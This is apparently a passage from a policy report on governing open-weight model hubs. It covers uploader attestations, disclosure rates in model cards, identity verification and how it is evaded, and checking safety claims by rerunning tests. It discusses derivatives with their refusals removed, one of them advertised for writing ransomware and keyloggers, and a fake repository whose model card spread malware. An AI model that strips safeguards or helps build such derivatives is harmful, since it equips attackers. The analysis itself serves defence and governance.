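The licence often contradicts the stated limits. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which in their view do not legally allow restrictions on use. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it. If an uploader certifies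 that a model is "not for cyberattacks" and releases it under Apache 2.0, the certification probably doesn't bind anyone who downloads the model.

The table gives a vague and a more precise version of each statement. The figures are invented. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests.

| Vague | What it leaves open | More precise |
|---|---|---|
| "Tested for safety" | One question typed into a chat window would make it true | "On November 3, 2026, the files with this hash refused 304 of 320 HarmBench requests, with these settings and this grading model" |
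| "Safeguards applied" | Which ones, by whom, and whether they survive in these files | "The parent's developer trained it to refuse. I then fine-tuned it on code and have not tested refusals since" |
| "For research use only" | Nearly everything | "I trained it to find bugs in C programs, on this dataset, and advertise it to security testers" |

### Where the wording could come from

The closest proposal to an attestation at upload came out of a workshop held in April 2024 by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, suggests that hubs could review the documentation of models that meet "specific criteria" before hosting them. It does not define the criteria. Reviewers would check whether the model card is complete,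 whether it is clear about training data, performance and known limitations, whether its advice on safe use is adequate, and whether the documentation shows that the model was appropriately tested. The hub would publish its checklist. Reviewers would not run the model, so they could notice that a test was missing but could not tell if a reported test had been invented.

Srikumar and colleagues had doubts about the idea themselves. Developers often release a series of quick revisions, and a review before each one would slow them down. Some projects work in the open from the start, so they have no single release to review. Srikumar and colleagues also worried that reviewing could turn a hub from a neutral platform into a publisher. Later that year, Partnership on AI repeated both the suggestion and the doubts in an expanded version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023).

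Attestations would ease some of these problems. If the uploader fills in fixed fields and signs them, software can check that nothing is missing, and the hub has to judge less often whether the content is adequate. Frequent revisions would still be awkward because every new set of weights has a new hash. A hub might let uploaders reuse a statement when only the model card or the code has changed, and ask for a new one when the weights change.

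NIST asks less of hubs. Its draft says hubs can adopt terms of service that reduce the risk of misuse, and can set up ways to monitor and report evidence of misuse. It does not mention collecting statements before an upload. The draft asks mainly original developers for detailed documentation, and it covers only models with at least tens of billions of weights.

Chae and colleagues have drafted a "safety card", which comes closest to an actual form. It has fields for:

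- the base model, and any other model whose outputs helped train this one;
- how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether people or another AI supplied the feedback;
- how it responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals);
- the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers;
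- intended and discouraged uses, known failures, and what nobody tested.

Under its rules, the statements apply to only one release. Anyone who modifies the model may refer to the parent model's card but may not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety evaluation after any significant change.

The card would need changes before anyone could sign it as an attestation. It is described as an "informational disclosure mechanism", not a guarantee. It has fields for a name and version but not a file hash. Scores on safety benchmarks are optional because Chae and colleagues think a model's origin matters more. Many items are single tick boxes, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks". A tick doesn't show how often the model resists, and an empty box could mean either that the model failed or that nobody tested it.

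With a registry, developers would make these statements to a government. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. An entry would include the model's size, training data and computation, its functions, and the method and results of any evaluations the developer had run. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and those that did not comply would face fines set as a percentage of turnover. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, which would give developers a commercial reason to register.

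This scheme would miss most of the uploads that make people worry about hubs. No model available in 2024 reached its threshold, and a developer would need to maintain entries only for the most capable models in a family. To keep the burden low, the proposal asks mostly for information that developers already have, so a developer who had run no tests would have no results to report. The twice-yearly confirmation is still worth borrowing, because people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release.

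### What uploaders disclose when nobody makes them

Several teams have counted what model cards contain, with very different results. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) searched 32,111 Hugging Face cards from October 2022 for keywords that mark each section. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) took 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024, ran Hugging Face's card scanner on them and discarded placeholder text. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool to turn the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard records. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers only 100 cards but also considers how much detail they give.

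| Study | Sample | Reports an evaluation | Reports risks, limits or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 15.4% | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 models, 2024 | 15.9% | 2.2% (risks and limitations) |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | – | 16.7% (limitations), 9.8% (safety risks) |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | Over 90% | About 65% (safety evaluation) |
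| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded, 2026 | – | 75.2% (safety keywords) |

The 75.2% figure greatly overstates safety reporting. Chae and colleagues counted a card if it contained any word from a long list that includes "capabilities", "availability" and "ecosystem". A card that praises a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count as having information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Chae and colleagues also note that the safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe what anyone tested. *AI Transparency Atlas* likewise reports that cards often mention safety evaluation but rarely describe it in depth.

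The 2.2% is probably the best estimate for ordinary uploads, because Chakraborti and colleagues removed automatically generated text. Some training tools create a card automatically and fill the risk section with phrases such as "More information needed". Even after adjusting for the different samples, they found much less real risk documentation than Liang and colleagues had. A hub that made safety fields compulsory could expect a lot of placeholder text and would have to reject it.

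Most of the evaluations aren't about safety either. Those Liang and colleagues describe measure how well a model performs its task, such as how accurately it classifies or translates text.

Uploaders of better models may not disclose more about their risks. Among 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in test scores was associated with 53% lower odds of having risk documentation. Larger models and models from larger teams were more likely to have it. The study covered only one leaderboard, which closed in 2024, and can't explain why higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation. Still, it gives no reason to expect capable models to come with good safety information if nobody requires it.

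These counts all measure what people do voluntarily, and they may do more if a hub requires it. Detailed model cards need not take long to write. Liang and colleagues report that, for an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote them for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. That time covers only the writing, and running new tests would add to it.

Hubs already ask for a few declarations. Civitai has asked people who upload image models whether the model depicts a real person. This is a good question for an attestation because the answer is yes or no and the uploader nearly always knows it. There seems to be no public count of how often uploaders answer truthfully. On Hugging Face, models with sexual content may have a "not for all audiences" tag. Chakraborti and colleagues note that moderators as well as developers add it, so the hub does not rely entirely on uploaders to label their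 models. Claims about performance have been unreliable. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between the results providers claim and those others get.

### Who can sign truthfully?

Suppose a company publishes a capable model with open weights, and three other people then upload versions of it. One fine-tunes it on medical questions. Another compresses it to run on a laptop by storing each weight less precisely. The third posts an exact copy, called a mirror.

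| Uploader | Knows first-hand | Does not know without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, computation, safeguards, its own test results | How other people's derivatives behave |
| Fine-tuner | The parent, the added data, the purpose of the change | Whether the parent's test results still hold |
| Compressor | The parent, the method and settings | How far the model's behaviour has changed |
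| Mirror | Where the file came from, why he posted it | Whether the developer's statements are true |

The original developer can sign all three statements, and it is the only one of the four likely to have results from before the safeguards were added. It also has the most to gain from a flattering account.

The fine-tuner can fully describe his own work, but he can say almost nothing about the resulting model's safety unless he tests it. He is likely to be working alone. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individuals contributed nearly 88% of the usable models they studied, and suggest that risk assessments designed for several specialists can overwhelm one person. A fine-tuner who trained on answers from another company's model may also have passed on some of that model's behaviors without knowing what they are.

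The compressor can't be sure that he has changed nothing that matters, though he may be right to think so. Han and Takahashi cite research in which pruning, a form of compression that deletes some of the weights, damaged a model's safety training. He would learn more from running a short standard test on the compressed files than from copying the developer's card. Without a test, he can truthfully certify only which model he compressed and how.

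Someone who mirrors a model needs to certify very little. If the copy has the same hash as the original, every true statement about the original's weights is also true of the copy, and the hub can link to the developer's attestation. The uploader should not sign that attestation, because he doesn't know whether the developer ran the tests. It is more useful to ask him whether the developer or another hub has withdrawn the model. The people who re-uploaded Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face would have had to disclose the ban or lie about it.

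Long chains of modifications are harder to certify. One person might merge two fine-tuned models that have different parents, and another might compress the result. Chae and colleagues describe how safety information becomes detached from a model as people pass it on. If every uploader certified only their own step and referred to the previous attestation by its hash, a reader could follow the chain back to the developer, or as far as an upload without an attestation.

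### "Not tested" as an answer

Most people who fine-tune or compress a model could honestly say only that they have not tested it for safety. If the attestation form did not allow this answer, many would copy the parent model's results or make something up. Chae and colleagues' safety card offers "Not tested" for some items, such as requests for malicious code. An attestation should offer it for every item, so that uploaders never have to leave a box empty to show that they did not test.

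The drawback of a "Not tested" option is that nearly everybody might choose it, since it takes no work and can't embarrass anyone. It also gives an uploader who suspects a bad result a reason not to test. An uploader who ran a test, disliked the result and ticked "Not tested" would be lying, but the lie would be hard to prove, because he may have run the test on his own computer and kept no record.

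A hub could accept "not tested" as an answer but treat untested derivatives of capable models as though they refused no requests. The uploader could then get better treatment by running a test, ideally a short standard one that the hub provided. For other models, "not tested" could have no consequence. This would leave most hobbyists alone, but the hub would need to know which models descend from capable ones.

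### A true statement about a dangerous model

A hub also needs a rule for what to do when an uploader honestly attests to a low refusal rate, such as the 7.5% reported for Audnai's GLM-5.3 derivative. The attestation would need to name the test, the number of requests and how the answers were judged. In separate tests, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. The two results may differ because the versions or the tests differ, but nobody can tell without those details. Even if the 7.5% figure is exactly right, the model will still attempt more than nine in ten of the harmful requests in that test.

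The creators of the GLM-5.3 derivative advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity" are just as open. They say they have tested it generating working keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and ransomware. They are therefore fairly frank about evaluations, safeguards and intended use. The stated purpose might even be legitimate, since security professionals do carry out attacks with the target's permission.

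If a hub published such statements and did nothing else, it would help attackers find suitable models. It could instead restrict access to the model, accept it only from uploaders with a verified identity, or refuse it. To choose, it would need a rule based on both what the model can do and how readily it does it. Bowen and colleagues sort models this way. They would allow the weights of a model with no dangerous abilities to be released even if it rarely refused harmful requests, though they would want better safeguards on its successors. If a model has dangerous abilities, they consider it unsafe to release the weights however reliably it refuses, because people can remove the refusals.

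Taken literally, this would count against GLM-5.3 itself, given its success at writing exploits, as well as its derivatives. A hub that wanted to keep the original and remove the derivatives would need another argument. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, offers one in Stokel-Walker's article. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees that as different from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. This seems right for people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. The argument is weaker for organised groups, which need only one member who can.

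Any such rule would also change what uploaders report. Audnai has an incentive to publish a low refusal rate today, because it attracts users and carries no clear penalty. If a rate below, say, 50% led to removal, it would instead have an incentive to falsely report 60% or tick "Not tested". The hub could remove the advantage of ticking "Not tested" by treating untested derivatives of capable models as though they refused nothing, but it would still need a way to catch false rates.

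## How would a hub establish who an uploader is, and does that reduce abuse?

A hub can check who an uploader is in many ways, from sending a confirmation email to having a trained official compare the uploader's face with their passport. Stronger checks make deception harder, but they also cost more to run and tend to shut out more honest people. Somebody who fails a check may publish elsewhere, so a drop in abuse on one hub doesn't prove that abuse has fallen overall.

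### From an email address to a passport

Most sites start with an email address. Clicking a link sent to that address shows that the uploader can read the mailbox, which they may have opened a minute earlier under any name. A code sent by text message shows that they can receive messages at a phone number, and a payment card shows that they have access to a bank account or a prepaid card. Some countries require phone companies to see photo identification before selling a SIM card, and banks nearly everywhere must identify their customers, so a phone number or card can help the police find an uploader later. But the hub itself learns little about who the uploader is, because it can't see the phone company's or the bank's records.

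On its own, each of these checks falls below the lowest of the three "identity assurance levels" (IALs) in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for checking identities. At every level, according to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, the organisation doing the check must collect the applicant's core personal details, including a government identifier such as a licence number, and compare them with a reliable source. It must also establish that the identity evidence is genuine and belongs to the applicant.

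| Level | Evidence | How applicants show it is theirs | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item, which can be fairly weak, such as a student card with a photo | A code sent to a confirmed address, a small bank payment, or a face comparison | Online or in person |
| IAL2 | A strong document, such as a driving licence, plus a weaker one; two strong ones; or one with cryptographic protection, such as an electronic passport | A face comparison by software or a person, a code sent by post, or a digital credential | Online or in person |
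| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A comparison with the applicant under a trained agent's supervision; the checker also keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image | In person or at a supervised kiosk |

A photograph of a passport and a live selfie, which many banks and apps ask for, can meet IAL1. IAL2 would also require a second document or a check of the digital signature on the passport's chip. Even for IAL1, a service that has only the photograph must confirm the details with a reliable source, which is hard for a hub with users all over the world. Punktum dk, which runs Denmark's domain registry, says it identifies Danish customers through the national electronic ID and looks them up in the population or company register. It has no equivalent for foreigners, so it assesses their risk and asks the riskier ones for documents. A hub would have the same problem with most of its uploaders.

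NIST also requires the checker to notify the applicant at a confirmed address, and it recommends a letter at the two higher levels. The notice may alert someone whose identity a criminal has used, but a letter could easily arrive after the uploaded model has been downloaded thousands of times.

NIST's levels apply to people. To verify a company, a hub would check its registration and beneficial owner, as a bank does, and confirm that whoever opened the account is authorised to act for it. Hugging Face checks much less for its "verified" badge, apparently little more than the organisation's email domain. This is still a fairly good check for a well-known company, because few outsiders can receive mail at its domain, but it is nearly useless for an unknown one, since anyone can buy a domain.

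### What a check costs, and whom it wrongly refuses

Automated identity checks are cheap. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised one that compares an identity document with a selfie for $1.50. At that price, a hub could check 100,000 people for $150,000, not including the cost of staff to help people the software rejects. Working out who owns a company costs far more.

Remote identity checks reject honest people fairly often. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them (±4.5 percentage points) and performed about equally well across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants.

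The test could not include people who never reach the selfie step. Some have no passport or driving licence, some have changed their name since their document was issued, and some come from countries whose documents the software reads badly. Hugging Face allows accounts from the age of 13, and many teenagers have no photo identification. NIST recommends that services offer more than one way to pass at IAL2, including a code sent by post to an address that the service has confirmed. The posted code helps people whose faces the software misjudges, but it requires an address register that the hub can consult, which some countries lack.

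Even a low error rate produces many wrongful refusals when nearly all uploaders are honest. Suppose a hub has 100,000 uploaders, of whom 100 are malicious, and its check stops 60% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The check would stop 60 malicious uploaders and refuse 1,998 honest ones, or about 33 honest uploaders for each malicious one stopped. The other 40 malicious uploaders would have verified accounts. Because only about 3% of the people who fail the check would be malicious, the hub could not reasonably treat failure as a sign of bad intent.

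These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Malicious people stopped | Honest people refused | Honest people refused for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 60 | 1,998 | 33 |
| The check wrongly refuses 10.5% | 60 | 10,490 | 175 |
| A second way to pass rescues nine in ten honest people | 60 | 200 | 3 |
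| Malicious people try three times, with a new identity each time | 22 | 1,998 | About 90 |
| The hub checks only 2,000 uploaders of capable models, 50 of them malicious | 30 | 39 | 1.3 |

Checking only the people who upload capable models improves the ratio most, if malicious uploaders are more common among them. The hub would check far fewer people, so staff could also review every failed check. Offering a second way to pass helps nearly as much, though it might also let some malicious people through.

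Repeated attempts weaken the check most. The 60% applies to a single attempt, and a malicious uploader who fails can try again with another identity, while an honest person has only one. To recognise a returning uploader, the hub would have to keep facial data or document numbers from people it had refused, which would be sensitive information for a website to hold.

### How the checks hold up against deception

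Nobody seems to have published the share of malicious people that identity checks stop on a model hub or a similar platform. Evidence from other fields suggests this share depends on how seriously the business takes the check and how much someone can gain by deceiving it.

An identity check can't work if the business responsible for it doesn't carry it out. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients check who those clients are. International rules require that the authorities be able to find a company's real owner, so in practice these firms must ask for identification. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants, sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, and asked what documents each firm would need. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, defined as a certified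 copy of a government photo ID, and 22% asked for none at all. A customer would have needed to contact about 12 firms outside the United States, or 11 inside it, to find one willing to form an untraceable company.

The researchers randomly assigned different kinds of customer to different firms, so differences in the firms' responses can be attributed to the kind of customer. In the international sample, 8.7% of inquiries from ordinary customers in countries such as Denmark and Australia produced an offer with no documents required. The figure was 8.9% for customers who came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, and 5.4% for suspected terrorist financiers. Telling firms about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties.

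When a customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of inquiries that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Findley and colleagues overstate this drop by calling it precipitous. The share that led to an offer that required no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so offering more money did not simply make it easier to stay anonymous.

The experiment tested whether firms asked for documents, but not whether they would have detected a forged one. A hub could make sure it always asks by building the request into its upload form. The near-perfect records of several countries that regulate these firms are more relevant to hubs. A hub that adopted identity checks voluntarily would have no outside auditor and would have a commercial reason to be lenient with people who bring it models.

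Stricter rules do not seem to have helped. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which governments had tightened the rules on company ownership. This time 10% of inquiries produced an offer with no documents, compared with 8.7% in the first round. They treat the comparison as tentative because they had searched for firms differently the second time and some firms had closed.

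They also point to the public ownership registers that many governments introduced in those years. These registers often don't verify what people enter, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Hugging Face's rule that a full name must be "accurate and valid" has the same weakness.

If a business does run the check, criminals can pay somebody else to get past it. Several organisations have collected the prices, which give a rough idea of how much each check adds to the cost of an attack:

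- The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the price of a text-message code for a fake account, averaged over a year to July 2025. Its researchers tried some of these services. One large provider's codes worked 21% of the time for US Facebook accounts, and another's more than 90%.
- Payments Industry Intelligence's *The dark web's discount identity market for bank biometrics* gives the price of an identity scan with a matching selfie. This pays for an attempt, which may fail.
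- Kaspersky's *Cybercriminals use Darknet to sell malicious Google Play apps* covers developer accounts on Google's app store. These are the nearest thing to an uploader's account on a hub, because their owners use them to publish software to strangers.
- Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* lists prices for verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and banks.
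- Indra (2025), in *We bought a verified bank account online. Financial institutions should be terrified*, looked at accounts with financial and other companies that had already passed identity checks.

| What the buyer gets | Published price |
|---|---|
| Text-message code (University of Cambridge) | $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $4.93 in Japan |
| Identity scan and selfie (Payments Industry Intelligence) | From about $30 |
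| Google Play developer account (Kaspersky) | $60 to $200 |
| Verified cryptocurrency account (Protos) | $20 to $1,170, depending on the company |
| Account that has passed identity checks (Indra) | About $350 on average |

Most of these are asking prices, and some sellers surely deliver nothing. Indra's company, Resistant AI, paid one seller for a business account and was able to log in about three hours later. The documents that came with it were fake, and the business was missing from the register where it should have appeared, so a financial company had verified a business that did not exist. Resistant AI sells fraud detection and has an interest in making the problem look large, and a single purchase can't show how many of the 150,000 offers it counted on Telegram in a month were real. CertiK's *KYC'd wallet sales on dark net markets* found advertisements for getting past cryptocurrency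 identity checks on only 4% of 300 dark-web markets, though it notes that sellers also use Telegram and Discord.

The Japanese price suggests identity rules can make deception more expensive. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification for them. But a fake account registered in one country usually works in another, so if a hub accepted phone numbers from anywhere, deceiving it would cost something closer to the British price.

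A higher price per account matters more when an attacker needs many accounts. At $350 each, thousands of fake accounts would be ruinously expensive. But publishing one model without its safeguards takes only one account, and $350 is little to a criminal group that hopes to profit, though it might well put off a hobbyist or a prankster. Identity checks at upload therefore work best against people who aren't very determined.

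An attacker can also buy an account that an honest person opened years ago. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 social media accounts listed for sale, with a median price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. About 30% of the accounts were created before 2020. A hub that checked people only when they signed up would not notice such a sale. To detect one, it would have to repeat the check, for example by asking for a new selfie before each upload of a capable model.

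North Korean IT workers have passed stricter checks than most hubs could apply. They take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names and send much of their pay to their government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired one of these workers, who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American.

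Such cases become known only when the deception succeeds and somebody later notices, so they can't show how often employers catch it at the start. A live face match against a genuine passport would have made some of these identities harder to use. It would not help if somebody were paid to pass the check for a stranger, using his own face and passport. The hub would then have his name instead of the uploader's, although the police could at least question him.

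### Does abuse fall, or does it move?

The best evidence on whether identity checks reduce abuse comes from domain names, the addresses of websites. Each country has a registry that controls names with that country's ending, such as .cn for China or .dk for Denmark. Two registries introduced identity checks suddenly enough to allow comparisons of abuse before and after.

Before December 2009, spammers bought .cn domain names in bulk, because China's registry had sold them for as little as one yuan (about 15 US cents) and asked for few documents. That month, the registry began to require paper forms and validation, and Krebs on Security (2010) reported that applicants had to hand in a business licence and an identity card. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the domains that appeared in spam over the following months. Within days,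 spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. By mid-January, they were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

The lowest price of a .cn name also rose to about $10 at around the same time, so Liu and colleagues cannot tell how much of the move the identity check caused. That matters less to a hub than the combined effect. The paperwork and the higher price together drove spammers out of .cn, but the rest of the world received just as much spam as before. Russia was about to adopt a similar rule in April 2010, and Krebs on Security expected the spammers to move again.

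Spammers also kept using .cn names for about six weeks after the change, apparently because they had a stock of them. That stock ran out as blocklists caught up with the names. If a hub announced an identity rule in advance, people could likewise upload models before it took effect, but unlike the blocked names, those models would keep working.

Denmark's results look much better. In November 2017 the registry began checking the identities of Danish and foreign customers. An analysis that month found 3,075 probable scam shops, 6.73% of all active web shops with .dk names. By the end of March 2018 there were 475, or 1.03%, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. The Goldstein Report's *DK Introduces Stronger Identity Checks And Sees 3,000 Scam Sites Closed* reports that about 50 remained after further checks on foreign customers.

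DIFO is the organisation responsible for .dk, so it was reporting on its own success, but a fall of 85% in four months is too large to put down to chance. The identity check may not be the only cause, because the registry also publishes most owners' names, and Punktum dk mentions this when it explains the fall. In June 2026 the registry also began to show publicly whether each owner has passed an identity check (Punktum dk, *We are now displaying the registrant's ID status*, 2026).

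DIFO did not count scam shops under other domain endings, so nobody knows how many of the 2,600 that disappeared reopened under .com. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that Danish telecoms companies currently block 3,578 domain names under court orders, of which only seven end in .dk and 1,009 end in .com. Danes can evidently still reach many illegal sites at other addresses. But the list doesn't show that the scam shops moved, because nearly all the blocks concern intellectual property or gambling, and there is no comparable figure from before 2017.

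The Danish and Chinese results are compatible, because only Liu and colleagues measured the total. The two kinds of abuse may also differ. A spammer hardly cares which domain ending a link has, but a fake shop that targets Danes benefits from a .dk name because Danish shoppers trust it, and would probably lose some customers by switching to another ending.

### Where would the models go?

Somebody who publishes a safeguard-removed model for people already looking for one is in much the same position as the spammer, because those people will follow a link to another site. Users have already moved models between hubs, for example by re-uploading Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face introduced identity checks, uploaders could go to ModelScope or OpenCSG, which are also open to any user.

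A model that moves to another site may still reach fewer people. Hugging Face offers search, rankings and downloads with a single command, and many people who come across a model there would not look for it on an obscure site. This would help if casual users cause a good share of the harm. There seems to be no published measurement of how far a model's downloads fall when it moves, but a hub could provide one by tracking downloads elsewhere of the models it has removed.

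Some sites aim to make it impossible to remove a model. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a service that copies openly licensed models from Hugging Face and distributes them as torrents, files that users download from each other's computers instead of from a central server. The service lists more than 669,000 eligible models and doesn't require an account to download them. Its front page showed a Qwen model labelled "Heretic", after the refusal-removing tool, among the recent additions.

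Pirate Face currently accepts a model only if it is already on Hugging Face and the person submitting it has a Hugging Face account. An identity check at Hugging Face would therefore also keep a refused uploader's models off Pirate Face. However, if Hugging Face accepted a model and later removed it, the torrent could remain available. Pirate Face plans to let people publish directly, which would end its dependence on Hugging Face.

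A torrent lasts only as long as somebody keeps sharing it. Most of the trending models on Pirate Face's front page appeared to be shared by fewer than ten computers, and several by just one, although the page shows more than a thousand for some GLM models. Popular models would probably survive removal from Hugging Face, but obscure ones might not. An uploader can also create a torrent without using any such site, in which case identity rules for hubs would not apply.

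### Verifying organisations to prevent impersonation

The case for identity checks is strongest when an attacker relies on impersonation. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026, and that a copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name "Open-OSS". The copy's model card was almost identical to OpenAI's but included instructions to run a file that installed malware on Windows computers. The malware stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

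HiddenLayer, the security company that reported the case, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake repository reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before it was removed by the site. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of victims is unknown and may be far smaller than the download count. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

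A modest identity check could help prevent such fake likes. Verifying 657 accounts would cost about $170 at the American price for a text-message code, or about $230,000 at $350 each. Hugging Face could count only likes from verified accounts when it ranks models and let everyone else use the site as before.

Verifying organisations also avoids most of the problems with checking individuals. There are far fewer organisations worth impersonating than individuals to check, and most of them already publish under their own names and can easily prove that they control a web domain. Someone impersonating OpenAI can't supply that proof, so the hub doesn't have to work out who is lying. An honest group that fails the check can still publish without a badge. Even Pirate Face, which advertises itself as impossible to ban, gives a badge to creators who verify their Hugging Face accounts, partly to prevent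 impersonation.

A badge helps only people who notice when it is missing. Reserving company names for verified accounts would not have caught the impostor either, because it did not call itself OpenAI. The hub could compare new model cards with those of verified organisations and label any close match as an unofficial copy. Many honest people republish models with the original card, so a label would be fairer than a ban. The label would also have appeared before the first download, whereas HiddenLayer found the malware only after the repository had reached the top of the list.

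Verification would not stop the attack Siddiq and colleagues describe, in which someone hijacks a trusted account and its badge. Hubs can reduce this risk by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, before anyone changes a verified organisation's files.

The Privacy Filter attack harmed people who downloaded a model, but most proposals for identity checks aim to protect third parties whom someone might use a model to attack. Organisation badges do little to protect those third parties. Audnai, who published the GLM-5.3 derivatives without safeguards, did not impersonate anyone, and the people who downloaded them knew what they were getting.

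## How could anyone tell that an attestation is false?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can rerun the tests the uploader reported. Few other signed statements are so easy to check. A bank can't observe how a customer earned his money in the past, and a marketplace can't inspect every charger a trader will ship.

A rerun is informative only if both people tested the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim about an AI system "bound" if other people can later work out exactly which system it describes. Claims about models on a company's own servers often fail this condition, because the company can change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the name. Ristea and Mavroudis made 69,600 observations of OpenAI's service under six model names over two months. OpenAI supplies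 a code to identify the configuration, but the code was not stable enough to do this for any of the names, even those that include a fixed date. Published weights avoid this problem as long as the attestation includes their hash.

### Which statements can someone check?

| Statement | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "These files refused 95% of harmful requests" | Repeat the test | Whether the uploader lied or tested differently |
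| "I did not weaken the safeguards" | Give the model and its parent the same requests | Whether a drop was deliberate |
| "The developer filtered weapons chemistry out of the training data" | Test what the model knows about it | What the data contained |
| "I made this for security testers" | Compare it with the training data and the advertising | What the uploader really wanted |
| "Not tested" | Almost no way | Whether he ran a test privately |

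Evaluation results are the easiest claims to check because anyone can rerun the evaluations, while claims about intentions mostly can't be checked. Testers can also probe safeguards, but this shows only how the model behaves now, not what somebody did to it. As Han and Takahashi's derivatives showed, fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so an uploader hasn't necessarily lied if a model refuses less than its parent.

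A simple rerun can be very cheap. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a Llama model with eight billion weights that cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) on a rented graphics chip. At that rate, 200 requests of 500 tokens each would cost 12 cents, plus the cost of grading the answers. A model with hundreds of billions of weights would cost far more. Some tests are also closed to most people. A serious weapons test needs experts and confidential questions, and in many countries it is a crime to generate child abuse images, even to test a model.

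Testers also need to know what to repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the technical document for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, not even how many items the test had. A hub could refuse an attestation with such gaps before anyone spent money on a rerun.

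### When is a gap too large to be chance?

Suppose an uploader certifies that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests. Someone reruns the test with 200 requests and counts 160 refusals, or 80%. If the certified rate were right, there should have been about 190.

Some difference is normal because 200 requests are only a sample. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample. For a true rate *p* and *n* requests, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is therefore 9.7 standard errors, and chance rarely produces a gap of three or more.

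The uploader's figure is also uncertain if it came from a sample. If he had counted 304 refusals in 320 requests, allowing for sampling error in both tests would reduce the gap to about 5.4 standard errors, which is still much too large to be due to chance.

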